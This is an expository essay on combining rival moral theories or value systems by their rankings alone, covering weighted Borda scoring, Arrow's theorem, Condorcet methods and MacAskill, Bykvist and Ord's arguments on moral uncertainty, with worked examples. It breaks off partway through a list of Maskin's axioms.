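# Comparing Rival Value Systems by Rankings Alone: Borda Scoring and Other Ordinal Methods

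## Rankings, intensities and the problem of comparing value systems

Ordinal methods combine value systems using only how each one ranks the options. A value system is a moral theory, or any settled set of values, that ranks options from best to worst. The methods come from social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Philosophers have applied them to a person who must act without knowing which moral theory is true. They are also relevant to parties with different values who must decide what to do with something they own together.

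Two value systems might disagree about how to use a thousand uninhabited star systems. Welfarists rank settlement first because it means more happy lives. They rank research stations second and untouched wilderness last, since they consider it a waste. Preservationists rank the three in reverse. Settling every system is therefore the worst available outcome by preservationist standards, and leaving them all wild is the worst by welfarist standards. Which of these losses is greater?

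The answer depends on more than a *ranking*, which is just the order of the options (for the welfarist, settlement above research above wilderness). It also depends on *intensity*, meaning how much better one option is than another. Two welfarists could agree on the order while one values the options at 10, 9 and 0 and the other at 10, 1 and 0. Getting research instead of settlement would be a small loss for the first welfarist but nearly as bad as getting wilderness for the second.

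Numbers like these usually sit on an *interval scale*, where the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary and only the proportions between differences have meaning, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling 10, 9 and 0 and adding 100 gives 120, 118 and 100. The information is the same, since the gap between research and wilderness is still nine times the gap between settlement and research. Rewriting 10, 9 and 0 as 3, 2 and 1 keeps the order but makes the two gaps equal. This would lose no information on an *ordinal scale*, where only the order has meaning.

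A *weight* is the influence a value system has before anyone looks at its ranking. Someone whose credence, or degree of belief, is 0.6 in the welfarist view and 0.4 in the preservationist view might use those figures as weights. A *share* is the fraction of a divisible resource that goes to a value system or to a use, so 600 of the thousand star systems is a share of 0.6. Inferring a share of 0.6 from a weight of 0.6 requires an argument.

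### Theories that only rank

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a weighted sum as the default way to settle the dispute. A decision-maker multiplies the value each theory assigns to an option by their credence in that theory, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. They call this value "choiceworthiness", meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. The sum makes sense only if every theory gives values on at least an interval scale and all the theories use the same unit.

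The standard way to derive intensities from a moral theory is to look at how it ranks gambles. Suppose that, on some form of utilitarianism, saving person A for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between saving nobody and saving both B and C. Then the difference in value between saving nobody and saving A equals the difference between saving A and saving both B and C. Enough comparisons of this kind determine an interval scale. This method works for any theory whose ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the orthodox account of choice under risk. One axiom, continuity, requires that for any best, middle and worst option there be some gamble between the best and the worst that is exactly as good as the middle one.

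MacAskill and colleagues argue that Kant's ethics violates at least that axiom. On their reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. They don't think it makes sense, even roughly, to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is bigger than the gap between lying and failing to help. So anyone with some credence in Kant's theory can't complete the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes Kantianism as even coarser, since it sorts acts into those that satisfy Kant's supreme principle and those that violate it. Common-sense morality grades acts as better and worse, but it rarely gives the relative sizes of the differences.

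*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions how many credible theories are purely ordinal. It considers three options: giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, or bombing a school. A purely ordinal theory can rank them in that order, but it cannot represent the second as a little worse than the first and the third as enormously worse than both. The paper concludes that this is absurd and that it might never be rational to give such a theory any credence.

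That seems right about pure orderings, but it doesn't let us calculate the sum, because knowing that one gap is much bigger than another doesn't give us a number to multiply by 0.4. The paper proposes representing such theories with ranges of values, much as Chile's latitude is a range rather than a point. In the limiting case, where a theory only ranks options, the decision rules that remain usable are very permissive. They generally forbid an option only if some alternative does at least as well on every theory and better on at least one.

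### No common unit

Even if every theory supplies intensities, there may be no way to compare them across theories. A rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it. MacAskill and colleagues ask which theory has more at stake in this choice, and find no intuitive answer and no evident way to work one out. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares the task to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. If one theory values only happiness and another only virtue, neither contains an exchange rate between the two goods.

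The star systems example shows how much the result depends on the choice of scale. Suppose the welfarist values for settlement, research and wilderness are 10, 9 and 0, with weight 0.6, and the preservationist values are 0, 6 and 10, with weight 0.4. On an interval scale, the preservationist values are just as accurate if we multiply or divide them all by ten. The weighted totals are as follows.

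| Use of the resource | Preservationist values 0, 6, 10 | Same values times ten | Same values divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Research | 7.8 | 29.4 | 5.64 |
| Wilderness | 4.0 | 40.0 | 0.4 |

Research wins in the first column, wilderness in the second, and settlement in the third. Everyone's values and credences are the same in all three columns, so the different winners result entirely from the arbitrary choice of unit.

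One way philosophers have tried to supply the missing unit is to look for common ground between theories. If welfare is the only good on one theory, and welfare and beauty are both goods on another, it is natural to let a unit of welfare count the same on both. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney develops a modest version of this approach, looking for classes of theories that share enough principles to support comparison. This is a good answer where it applies, but it doesn't obviously help us compare utilitarianism with Kant's ethics, or the welfarist's values with the preservationist's in the example above.

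Another approach is *normalization*, which rescales each theory's numbers to a common size before adding them. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal for every theory. The first column of the table already does that, since both sets of values run from 0 to 10. But the rescaling then depends on which options are available. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, the rate at which two theories trade off can change from one choice to the next, and someone who follows the rule can make a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative on every theory they take seriously. Equalizing the spread of values over all possible options avoids this dependence, but it requires a way to weight those options, and it is not obvious that a non-arbitrary one exists.

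### Theories as voters

Some philosophers concluded that nobody can weigh rival moral theories against each other. MacAskill and colleagues report that John Broome called the problem "devastating" for accounts of decision under moral uncertainty, and that Derek Parfit called it "fatal". MacAskill and colleagues reply that adding up values is the right rule when the information for it exists, but that a different rule can be right when it doesn't. Their model is an election, in which an electoral officer must declare a result from voters' rankings alone, without knowing how strongly one voter feels compared with another.

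In the analogy, each moral theory is a voter and its ranking of the options is its ballot. A theory's credence sets its number of votes, so a theory with credence 0.6 counts like sixty voters in a hundred who all submit the same ballot. This is attractive because rankings need no common unit. The preservationist ranking is wilderness above research above settlement in all three columns of the table, so a method that uses only rankings and weights must give one answer where addition gave three. Such a method can also include a theory like Kant's (on the ordinal reading) without requiring made-up numbers for it.

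The analogy between moral theories and voters is imperfect. Voters lie about their preferences when it helps them, and a good deal of voting theory deals with that problem. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the problem doesn't arise with moral theories, because the person deciding already knows how each theory ranks the options. It does arise if the "theories" are the commitments of real parties who report their own rankings in a negotiation. Social choice theorists also usually assume the same kind of information from everyone, whereas a person may face some theories that include intensities and others that don't.

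A less welcome difference is the reason ballots contain only rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it is often impossible to elicit anything more from voters. Someone weighing two theories that both have intensities already has more. She knows that research is a near-perfect substitute for settlement on the first welfarist's values, and she would have to ignore this under a purely ordinal method. Kant's theory may have no such information to ignore, but utilitarianism has plenty, so the case for rankings is much stronger for theories that only rank than for theories that merely lack a common unit.

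### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Rankings bring a difficulty of their own. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of combining two or more rankings of three or more options can meet five conditions at once:

- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Its output is itself a complete ranking with no circles in it.
- If everyone ranks x above y, so does the output.
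- No single voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others think.
- The output's order of x and y depends only on how the voters order x and y.

The last condition is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Each condition sounds mild, and the theorem covers conflicting value rankings as well as voters.

Majority voting on each pair of options can produce a cycle, with no best option. For example, three value systems with equal weight might rank three options as x, y, z; as y, z, x; and as z, x, y. Two thirds of the weight then favours x over y, two thirds favours y over z, and two thirds favours z over x. Unequal weights can remove the cycle, but they can also let one value system decide every comparison. If two value systems have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, weighted majority voting follows the ranking of the heavier one on every pair. That makes it a dictator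 in Arrow's sense, although its weight is well short of 1.

Most familiar voting methods for three or more options violate independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice gives an example with fifteen voters and four options under the Borda count, which awards four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on. With the original ballots, z beats x by 52 points to 51. Then one voter changes her ranking from y, x, z, w to x, y, w, z. She still ranks x above z, and nobody else changes their ballot, but x now beats z by 52 to 51 because she has moved y below x and w above z.

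Adding intensities to the rankings does not by itself solve these problems. Amartya Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, recalls his earlier proof that Arrow's result still holds when each person's values are measured on a full interval scale, as long as one person's scale cannot be compared with another's.

Arrow's theorem still applies when value systems measure intensity on an interval scale, because independence requires us to rank each pair of options using only the values of those two. Suppose a value system gives two options 10 and 9. An interval scale lets us multiply by ten and subtract 90, which changes the values to 10 and 0, so a narrow gap and a wide one carry the same information. Intensity within a value system is a ratio between gaps, which requires at least three options, so independence leaves only the order of each pair.

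So anyone who keeps the other four conditions has two ways out. One is to find some way to compare the parties. Sen notes that even ordinal comparisons are enough, meaning judgements of who is better off than whom, but not by how much. These make it possible to rank outcomes by how well off the worst-off party is. Moral theories, though, seem to lack this kind of comparison. The other way out is to drop independence and let third options affect how two options are ranked against each other, as the Borda count does. Whether that is a defect or a sensible use of evidence depends on what we can infer about the two options from a third option's place in a ranking.

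### Choosing and dividing

Everything above concerns picking one option from a list. The star systems are divisible, so the parties might also split them. A method that does well at picking one option can do badly at dividing the star systems.

Sen uses the division of a cake to show that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when each party cares only about the size of its own slice. In one example, three parties with equal weight compare three divisions: A (60, 40 and 0 percent), B (0, 60 and 40 percent) and C (40, 0 and 60 percent). The second and third parties prefer B to A, the first and third prefer C to B, and the first and second prefer A to C. In elections such cycles depend on an unlucky pattern of opinion, but here they come from the task itself, since any two parties can always gain by taking the third's share. Sen argues that questions of distribution call for comparisons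 between people, which votes do not directly supply.

Rankings of uses also omit how much more one use is worth than another, which is needed to judge a split. If value grows in proportion to the amount of resource, half settlement and half wilderness is worth 5 to each of the two welfarists. The one with values 10, 9 and 0 would prefer research everywhere, which is worth 9. The one with values 10, 1 and 0 would prefer the split, because research everywhere is worth only 1. They disagree about whether the split is worth having, even though they rank the three pure uses identically.

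## How weighted Borda scoring works

The Borda count gives up Arrow's independence condition, so an option's place among all the others can count for or against it. In the weighted version, each value system supplies one ranking and its weight determines how much that ranking counts. The calculation has five steps:

1. List the available options.
2. Write down each value system's ranking of them.
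3. Score every option on each ranking by counting the options below it and subtracting the number above it.
4. Multiply each score by the weight of the value system it came from.
5. Add up each option's results. The highest total wins, and the totals put the other options in order.

If wᵢ is the weight of value system i, the formula is:

Score of x = Σᵢ wᵢ × (number of options below x in ranking i − number of options above x in ranking i)

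With three options and no ties, first place is worth 2, second place 0 and last place −2. With four options, the places are worth 3, 1, −1 and −3.

Many accounts use a simpler score that counts only the options below, so three places are worth 2, 1 and 0. When there are no ties, this always produces the same order as the full score. If there are n options, each of the other n − 1 is either below x or above it, so the full score is twice the number below, minus (n − 1). Doubling every score and subtracting the same number from each doesn't change their order. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026), a paper on voting rules, calls the full version the "centred" score because the scores of all the options add up to zero. A negative total therefore means that an option did worse than average.

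It also makes no difference whether the weights are fractions or percentages. *Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs* (2024) defines a Borda rule with a separate weight for each voter and notes that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change the result.

In the star systems example, the welfarist ranking had weight 0.6 and the preservationist ranking 0.4. Settlement scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, research scores 0 and wilderness scores −0.4. Settlement wins whatever scale the preservationist values are on. But this isn't much of a compromise, because when two value systems have exactly opposite rankings, the rule returns the ranking of the one with more weight. With three value systems, the other two can outweigh the heaviest.

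### The Judge case

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, Julia, who must give a verdict on a man accused of murder. She is very confident that he is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can find him guilty (A), call for a retrial (B) or find him innocent (C). A retrial would end in acquittal later, when a riot is much less likely.

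Julia divides her credence between three moral theories. She gives 35% to a form of utilitarianism that ranks the options A, B, C, and 34% to a form of common-sense morality that ranks them B, C, A. The remaining 31% goes to a deontological theory (one based on duties and prohibitions) that ranks them C, B, A. The table uses the simpler score, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second.

| Theory and ranking | Weight | A: guilty | B: retrial | C: innocent |
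|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: A, B, C | 35 | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| Common-sense: B, C, A | 34 | 0 | 68 | 34 |
| Deontological: C, B, A | 31 | 0 | 31 | 62 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 134 | 96 |

The retrial wins easily. The guilty verdict has the most first-choice weight, but it comes last overall because the value systems holding the other 65% of the weight rank it last. The full formula gives the same order, with totals of −60 for A, 68 for B and −8 for C.

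MacAskill and colleagues think this is the intuitively right answer, since Julia is certain that a retrial is at least the second-best option. But the intuition may come partly from horror at convicting an innocent man.

That horror is a judgement about intensity, which a purely ordinal case is supposed to exclude. The argument is clearer when the options are labelled only with letters. One option never ranks below second, while the other ranks last in value systems that carry nearly two thirds of the weight.

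### My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option

Two simpler rules also need no common unit of value. Under *My Favourite Theory*, a decision-maker should follow the theory she has most credence in. Under *My Favourite Option*, she should choose the option most likely to be permissible. In a case without ties, this is the option ranked first by theories with the most combined credence. Julia should find the man guilty under both rules, because utilitarianism is her likeliest theory and because 35% of her credence ranks that option first, compared with 34% and 31% for the other two.

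Both rules ignore everything below first place. If the common-sense and deontological theories moved the guilty verdict from last place to second, neither rule's choice would change. My Favourite Option is a scoring procedure like Borda's, except that it awards one point for first place and none for any other. Borda scoring uses the whole ranking, so utilitarianism needs a lead in credence of far more than one percentage point for the guilty verdict to win. If Julia's credence in utilitarianism rose while her credences in the other two theories stayed in the same ratio, the retrial would keep winning until utilitarianism reached about 60%.

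Another problem with My Favourite Theory is that its advice depends on how we count theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it. She then learns that her utilitarianism was two slightly different theories, and gives each 30%. Her favourite theory now forbids the killing, although she still has 60% credence that it is permissible. My Favourite Option avoids this problem, and so does Borda scoring, because two theories with the same ranking contribute exactly what one theory with their combined weight would.

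Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of My Favourite Theory, propose treating two theories as one only if the decision-maker is certain that they will never disagree about what to do. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves every real theory with a tiny credence. Someone could have 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She would have to follow utilitarianism even where all 98 other theories opposed it. This seems like a serious problem for Gustafsson and Torpman's proposal.

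However, Borda scoring faces at least one of the same objections as its rivals. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that following one's favourite theory through a series of choices can be worse than making the opposite choices, both in expected moral value and according to every theory one takes seriously. He argues that My Favourite Option and the Borda rule have the same problem. So the Judge case gives us a reason to prefer Borda scoring for a single decision, but it doesn't show how well Borda scoring does over a series of them.

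### The same scores from pairwise comparisons

We can get the same scores by comparing the options two at a time. Option x's *margin* over a rival is the total weight of the value systems that favour x minus the total weight of those that favour the rival. Its score is the sum of its margins over all the other options.

In Julia's case, the guilty verdict loses to a retrial by 65% of the weight to 35%, a margin of −30. It loses to an innocent verdict by the same margin. The retrial beats an innocent verdict by 69% to 31%, a margin of 38. Each row below gives one option's margins.

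| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: guilty | – | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| B: retrial | 30 | – | 38 | 68 |
| C: innocent | 30 | −38 | – | −8 |

The sums match the full formula because both methods add the same items in a different order. For each value system, x gains the system's weight for every rival ranked below it and loses that weight for every rival ranked above it. The original procedure adds these gains and losses one value system at a time, and the pairwise form adds them one rival at a time. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) states the general result that one candidate has a higher Borda score than another exactly when the sum of its margins is greater.

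The margins alone determine the scores, so even quite different sets of moral theories will produce the same scores if they divide the weight in the same way on each pair. If the weight divides equally on every pair, all the options score zero and tie, which is one of the conditions that social choice theorists use to single out the Borda rule. The size of a victory also matters, so a large margin over one rival can make up for a small defeat by another.

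### Ties

Borda scoring subtracts the number of options ranked above an option because theories can rank options as tied. Suppose Julia has credence in only two theories. The first, with weight 55, ranks the guilty verdict first and treats the other two options as equally bad. The second, with weight 45, ranks the retrial first, the innocent verdict second and the guilty verdict last.

If we count only the options ranked below each one, the guilty verdict wins with 110 points, followed by the retrial with 90 and the innocent verdict with 45. The full formula gives them 20, 35 and −55, so the retrial wins.

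The full formula handles ties better than the simpler count. If the first theory broke its tie by putting the retrial second, the retrial's full score would be 90. If it put the retrial last, the score would be −20. The full formula gives the tied retrial 35, halfway between these, which is a natural way to treat a theory that favours neither option. The simpler count gives both the retrial and the innocent verdict the points for last place, although they can't both be last.

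*Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (2016) compares four other conventions for scoring ties, using a ballot with five candidates where a and b tie for first, c and d tie behind them, and e is last. Without ties, the places would be worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, a total of 10.

| Points for tied candidates | a and b, each | c and d, each | e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest place they share | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
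| Highest place they share | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| One point per group below | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Average of the places they share | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 10 |

Counting only the options ranked below a given option gives the scores in the first row. Subtracting the number ranked above it from the number ranked below gives 3, −1 and −4. Each of these is twice the corresponding score in the last row, minus 4. *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) also uses the averaging convention.

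MacAskill and colleagues mention another version of Borda scoring, in which the option in place i out of n gets n − i points, plus half a point for each option it ties with. This works only if tied options all take the lowest place they share. Candidates a and b, tied at the top of five, must both count as second, which gives them 5 − 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 points each. If both counted as first, they would get 4.5.

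MacAskill and colleagues want every theory to assign the same total number of points, because otherwise some theories would arbitrarily get extra voting power. The same issue comes up in elections when voters rank only some of the candidates. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) considers five candidates, with 5 points for first place and 1 for last, so a complete ballot gives 15 points in total. A ballot that ranks only three candidates gives 12 under one common method and 6 under another. The paper objects that these unequal totals count some voters more than others, and it favours a version proposed by the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which every ballot gives the same total.

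Equal totals don't guarantee an equal say, though. We could add 0.4 points to every candidate in the first row of the table to bring its total up to 10, but this would change nothing, since the gaps between candidates would stay the same. The better argument for averaging comes from the pairwise form. Each value system awards one point for each pair of options, giving it to the higher-ranked one or splitting it equally if they tie. Five options make ten pairs, and every pair is worth one point, so the total is always 10.

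### From Borda to moral uncertainty

The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda set out to show that the candidate with the most first-place votes may be the one the electors like least. In his example, 8 of 21 electors rank candidate A first, 7 rank B first and 6 rank C first, but the 13 who prefer B or C all rank A last. He compared B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a weaker third.

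As a remedy, Borda proposed that electors rank all the candidates, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. C then wins with 47 points, ahead of B with 42 and A with 37, which reverses their order by first-place votes. He justified the equal steps between places by arguing that nothing in a ranking justifies putting the middle candidate closer to one neighbour than to the other.

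Borda also proved that pairwise elections lead to the same result. A candidate gets two votes in the pairwise contests for each first place, one for each second place and none for each third place. A, B and C therefore get 16, 21 and 26 votes, each 21 fewer than their points under the ranking method. Borda recommended ranking as more practical, since the number of pairwise elections grows quickly as candidates are added.

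He also showed when My Favourite Option is certain to agree with Borda scoring. With three candidates, the leader in first-place votes is certain to win on points only if it has more than two thirds of those votes, and with four it needs more than three quarters. Julia's guilty verdict could win with about 60% of her credence because the rest isn't arranged in the worst possible way for it.

The date of the proposal is uncertain. Borda's memoir appeared in the Academy's volume for 1781, with the claim, in a note, that he had presented the ideas in 1770. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, shows from the Academy's records that Borda read the memoir on 21 July 1784. A week earlier, the Marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's secretary, had announced his own book on voting. Condorcet then added Borda's memoir to the delayed 1781 volume, which was about to go to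 press. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, notes that no archival evidence of the 1770 presentation has emerged, although Borda may well have discussed the idea at the time. According to the biographical page *Jean-Charles de Borda*, the Academy adopted his method for its elections in about year VI of the Revolutionary calendar (1797–98), but had apparently abandoned it by year VIII, under Napoleon Bonaparte's influence.

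Borda ended his memoir by remarking that the same rules apply when a society deliberates, because it is then holding an election among opinions. But his voters were still people, and he assumed that they all counted equally. MacAskill's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), applied the method to moral theories, weighted by credence. The thesis already contains the Judge case, with the same credences, and already defines an option's score as the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. It also proposes measuring the size of options instead of counting them, in response to the objection that splitting one option into two can change the winner.

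MacAskill published the argument in *Mind* in 2016 as "Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem", and most of the chapter on ordinal theories in the 2020 book is based on that article. In the chapter, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule as the default for theories that only rank options, but reject it for theories that also specify how much better one option is than another.

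## Borda scoring against other ways of combining rankings

Borda scoring adds up an option's margins over all its rivals, so a large win over one rival can outweigh a narrow loss to another. Many voting theorists reject that trade-off and hold that an option should win if it beats every other option head to head, however narrowly. This principle goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, and the methods that follow it are the main competitors to Borda scoring.

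### Condorcet methods

One option beats another if the value systems that rank it higher have more total weight than those that rank it lower. An option that beats all the others is a *Condorcet winner*, and a *Condorcet method* is any rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In the Judge case the retrial beats both verdicts, so Julia should call for a retrial under every Condorcet method, as she should under Borda scoring.

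The two approaches can also disagree. Maskin (2022), in *Arrow’s Theorem, May’s Axioms, and Borda’s Rule*, considers a case in which 45% of the voters rank three options in the order x, z, y and the other 55% rank them y, x, z. Option y is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by 55 to 45. But with 2 points for first place and 1 for second, x gets 145 points per 100 voters, y gets 110 and z gets 45. Borda scoring picks x because x never comes below second, while y comes last in 45% of the rankings.

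If two value systems have weights of 0.45 and 0.55, every Condorcet method follows the heavier one, as majority voting does. Borda scoring sometimes lets the lighter one prevail, and it isn't obvious which approach is better. MacAskill and colleagues compare the choice to a tennis tournament in which one player narrowly wins every match, while another loses to her by two points and beats everyone else by a wide margin. They think there is a case for each player.

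Condorcet methods do have an advantage when voters can lie. Suppose the value system with 45% of the weight really ranks the options x, y, z. Borda scoring then picks y, by 155 points to 145. If the party with those values reports x, z, y instead, it gets its favourite, x. The lie would not change the winner under a Condorcet method, because y still beats both other options. This advantage matters only when real parties report their own rankings, as in a negotiation.

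A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist. In MacAskill and colleagues' Hiring Decision case, a manager named Jason must choose between three applicants. A is a single mother with no other options for work, B is the best qualified and comes from a privileged background, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other work options. Jason has 30% credence in a virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C. He has 30% in a theory based only on qualifications, which ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in a form of consequentialism that ranks them C, A, B.

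Here A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Because this is a cycle, a Condorcet method needs a further rule to settle it. The *Simpson–Kramer method* selects the option whose worst defeat has the smallest margin. A and B each lose once by 40 points, while C loses once by 20, so the method selects C.

Borda scoring agrees, with 110 points for C, 100 for A and 90 for B. MacAskill and colleagues think this is clearly right. The three rankings are rotations of one another, so each applicant comes first once, second once and last once. Only the credences favour one ranking over another, and the ranking with the most credence should therefore prevail.

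### Updating Consistency and Tactical Decisions

MacAskill and colleagues object to Condorcet methods mainly because of how these methods handle changes in the weights. The weights are the decision-maker's credences, which shift whenever she hears a good argument. Their proposed condition, *Updating Consistency*, applies when a theory and the combined ranking both put x above y. If the decision-maker then raises her credence in that theory and lowers her other credences in proportion, x must stay above y.

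They argue that when theories only rank options, an option's overall standing should depend only on how highly the theories rank it and how much credence each theory has. It would then be perverse if more credence in a theory hurt an option relative to one the theory ranks lower.

The Simpson–Kramer method can do exactly that. In the Tactical Decisions case, a military commander named Jane must take aid to a distant town through enemy territory. She and the enemy have 100 soldiers each, and she has four options:

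- **A:** bomb a hospital as a distraction, which kills 10 civilians but no soldiers on either side.
- **B:** bomb an ammunition factory, which kills 10 engineers. Ten soldiers on each side also die.
- **C:** go ahead moderately armed, in which case 25 soldiers on each side die.
- **D:** go ahead heavily armed, in which case 5 of her soldiers and all 100 enemy soldiers die.

Jane divides her credence among five theories, which differ over whether enemy soldiers count and whether there is a special objection to killing as a means to an end.

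| Theory | Ranking | Credence before (16ths) | Credence after (20ths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A, B, C, D | 5 | 5 |
| Partialist consequentialism | D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | D, A, C, B | 3 | 3 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | B, C, D, A | 4 | 4 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | C, D, B, A | 1 | 5 |

She then hears new arguments for thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 5/20. Her credences in the other four theories stay in the same ratio to one another. The next table gives each option's worst defeat and its Borda points, counting 3 points for first place and 0 for last.

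| Option | Worst defeat before | Worst defeat after | Borda points before | Borda points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, by D | 10, by D | 27 | 27 |
| B | 6, by A | 2, by A and by D | 26 | 30 |
| C | 8, by B | 4, by B | 19 | 31 |
| D | 4, by C | 8, by C | 24 | 32 |

The Simpson–Kramer method picks D before the change and B after it. But thoroughgoing non-consequentialism ranks D above B, so increasing credence in the theory has made the outcome worse by the theory's own ranking. This happens because the theory ranks C above D and B above A, so the extra credence doubles the size of D's defeat by C and shrinks B's defeat by A. Both effects help B, which the theory ranks third out of four. MacAskill and colleagues report that two more sophisticated Condorcet methods, the Schulze method and Ranked Pairs, pick the same options before and after.

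The change moves the Borda ranking in the right direction. Before the change, Borda scoring orders the options A, B, D, C, the reverse of thoroughgoing non-consequentialism's ranking. Afterwards the order is D, C, B, A, which agrees with that ranking on every pair except C and D. A footnote in the book puts B ahead of C because it multiplies by 4 instead of 5 in the updated scores, but this doesn't affect the argument.

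It is easy to show that Borda scoring always satisfies Updating Consistency. Suppose x leads y by S points overall, and a theory with weight w gives x d more points than y. If the theory's weight rises to w′ and the other weights shrink in proportion, the new lead is:

New lead = [(1 − w′) / (1 − w)] × S + [(w′ − w) / (1 − w)] × d

Both terms are positive when S and d are, so x stays ahead. A *scoring rule* awards a fixed number of points for each place and adds them up. Any such rule passes the test as long as a higher place never earns fewer points, even if the steps between places are unequal.

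MacAskill and colleagues conclude that every Condorcet method violates Updating Consistency. They rely on a theorem that the economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988, which shows that every method that always elects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, sometimes gives a voter a worse result for voting than for staying at home. The theorem applies to methods that name a single winner, and it requires at least four candidates and an electorate that can grow large. Credence meets the last requirement because we can divide it as finely as we like.

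But Borda scoring isn't the only method that satisfies Updating Consistency. My Favourite Theory does too, because when a theory gains credence, either it becomes the favourite and its ranking determines the result, or the favourite stays the same and nothing changes. My Favourite Option also satisfies it, since it is a scoring rule. MacAskill and colleagues reject both for ignoring most of the available rankings, and suggest requiring every place to earn strictly more points than the place below it. That requirement still allows many scales, such as 10, 9 and 0 points for three places, or 10, 1 and 0.

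### Young's axioms and the role of Cancellation

The mathematician H. Peyton Young showed in 1974 how to narrow the choice down to one scale. His theorem covers methods that choose a winner, or several tied winners, from the strict rankings of any finite number of voters. Borda scoring is the only such method that meets these four conditions:

- **Neutrality:** the method treats all options alike, so if two options trade places in every ranking, they trade places in the result.
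- **Faithfulness:** if there is only one voter, that voter's top option wins.
- **Consistency:** if two separate groups, voting on their own, would have any winners in common, then the combined group chooses exactly those common winners.
- **Cancellation:** if the voters divide equally on every pair of options, all the options tie.

Consistency is quite attractive for moral uncertainty. If someone's consequentialist theories together recommend a retrial, and her non-consequentialist theories together do too, it would be odd for the full set to recommend something else. Consistency also narrows the options considerably. As Maskin notes, Young proved in 1975 that only scoring rules satisfy consistency, neutrality and *anonymity* (equal treatment of voters).

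Cancellation then requires the points to fall in equal steps from each rank to the next. Suppose value systems with half the total weight rank three options A, B, C, and the rest rank them C, B, A. Every pair of options is evenly split, so Cancellation requires a three-way tie. A and C each earn half the first-place points plus half the last-place points, while B earns the second-place points. These totals are equal only if second place is worth the average of first and last. With more options, the examples are more complicated but also lead to equal steps.

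The same example raises the obvious objection to Cancellation. No theory ranks B last, and many people would prefer it to a gamble on which of two opposed theories is right. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this preference is the ordinal version of risk aversion. They use a risk-neutral weighted sum for theories with comparable intensities, and they see no reason to take a different attitude to risk when theories only rank options.

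This reply answers only part of the objection. Whether a risk-neutral person treats the middle option as equal to the other two depends on how good the middle option is. With equal weights on the welfarist and preservationist values, Borda scoring ties all three uses of the star systems. But suppose that, on a common scale, the welfarist rates the three uses 10, 9 and 0 and the preservationist rates them 0, 6 and 10, with research as the middle option. Research then has an expected value of 7.5, and the other uses have 5 each. If both rated research at only 1, its expected value would be 1. Risk neutrality supports a tie only if research is, on average, halfway between the best and worst options, and the rankings don't show whether it is.

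### Maskin's weaker independence condition

Maskin reaches Borda scoring another way, starting from Arrow's theorem. He thinks Arrow's independence condition serves a good purpose, stopping spoilers, but is stricter than it needs to be for that.

His example of a spoiler comes from the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio, another 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and the remaining 35% Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins on first-place votes, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% moved Rubio from first place to last, Kasich would win. So under this method, whether Kasich or Trump wins depends on where voters rank Rubio, even if no voter changes their mind about Kasich and Trump.

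Arrow's condition rules this out. Maskin's *modified independence* relaxes it by letting the result also depend on how many options each voter ranks between x and y. The overall order of x and y must stay the same if every voter keeps them in the same order with the same number of options between them. This still excludes the spoiler effect, since none of the 25% ranks Rubio between the other two. But it allows for the possibility that a voter who ranks several options between x and y sees a bigger difference between them.

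Maskin proves that Borda scoring is the only method that satisfies modified independence together with five other conditions:

- The method gives a complete ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It satisfies anonymity.
- It satisfies neutrality.
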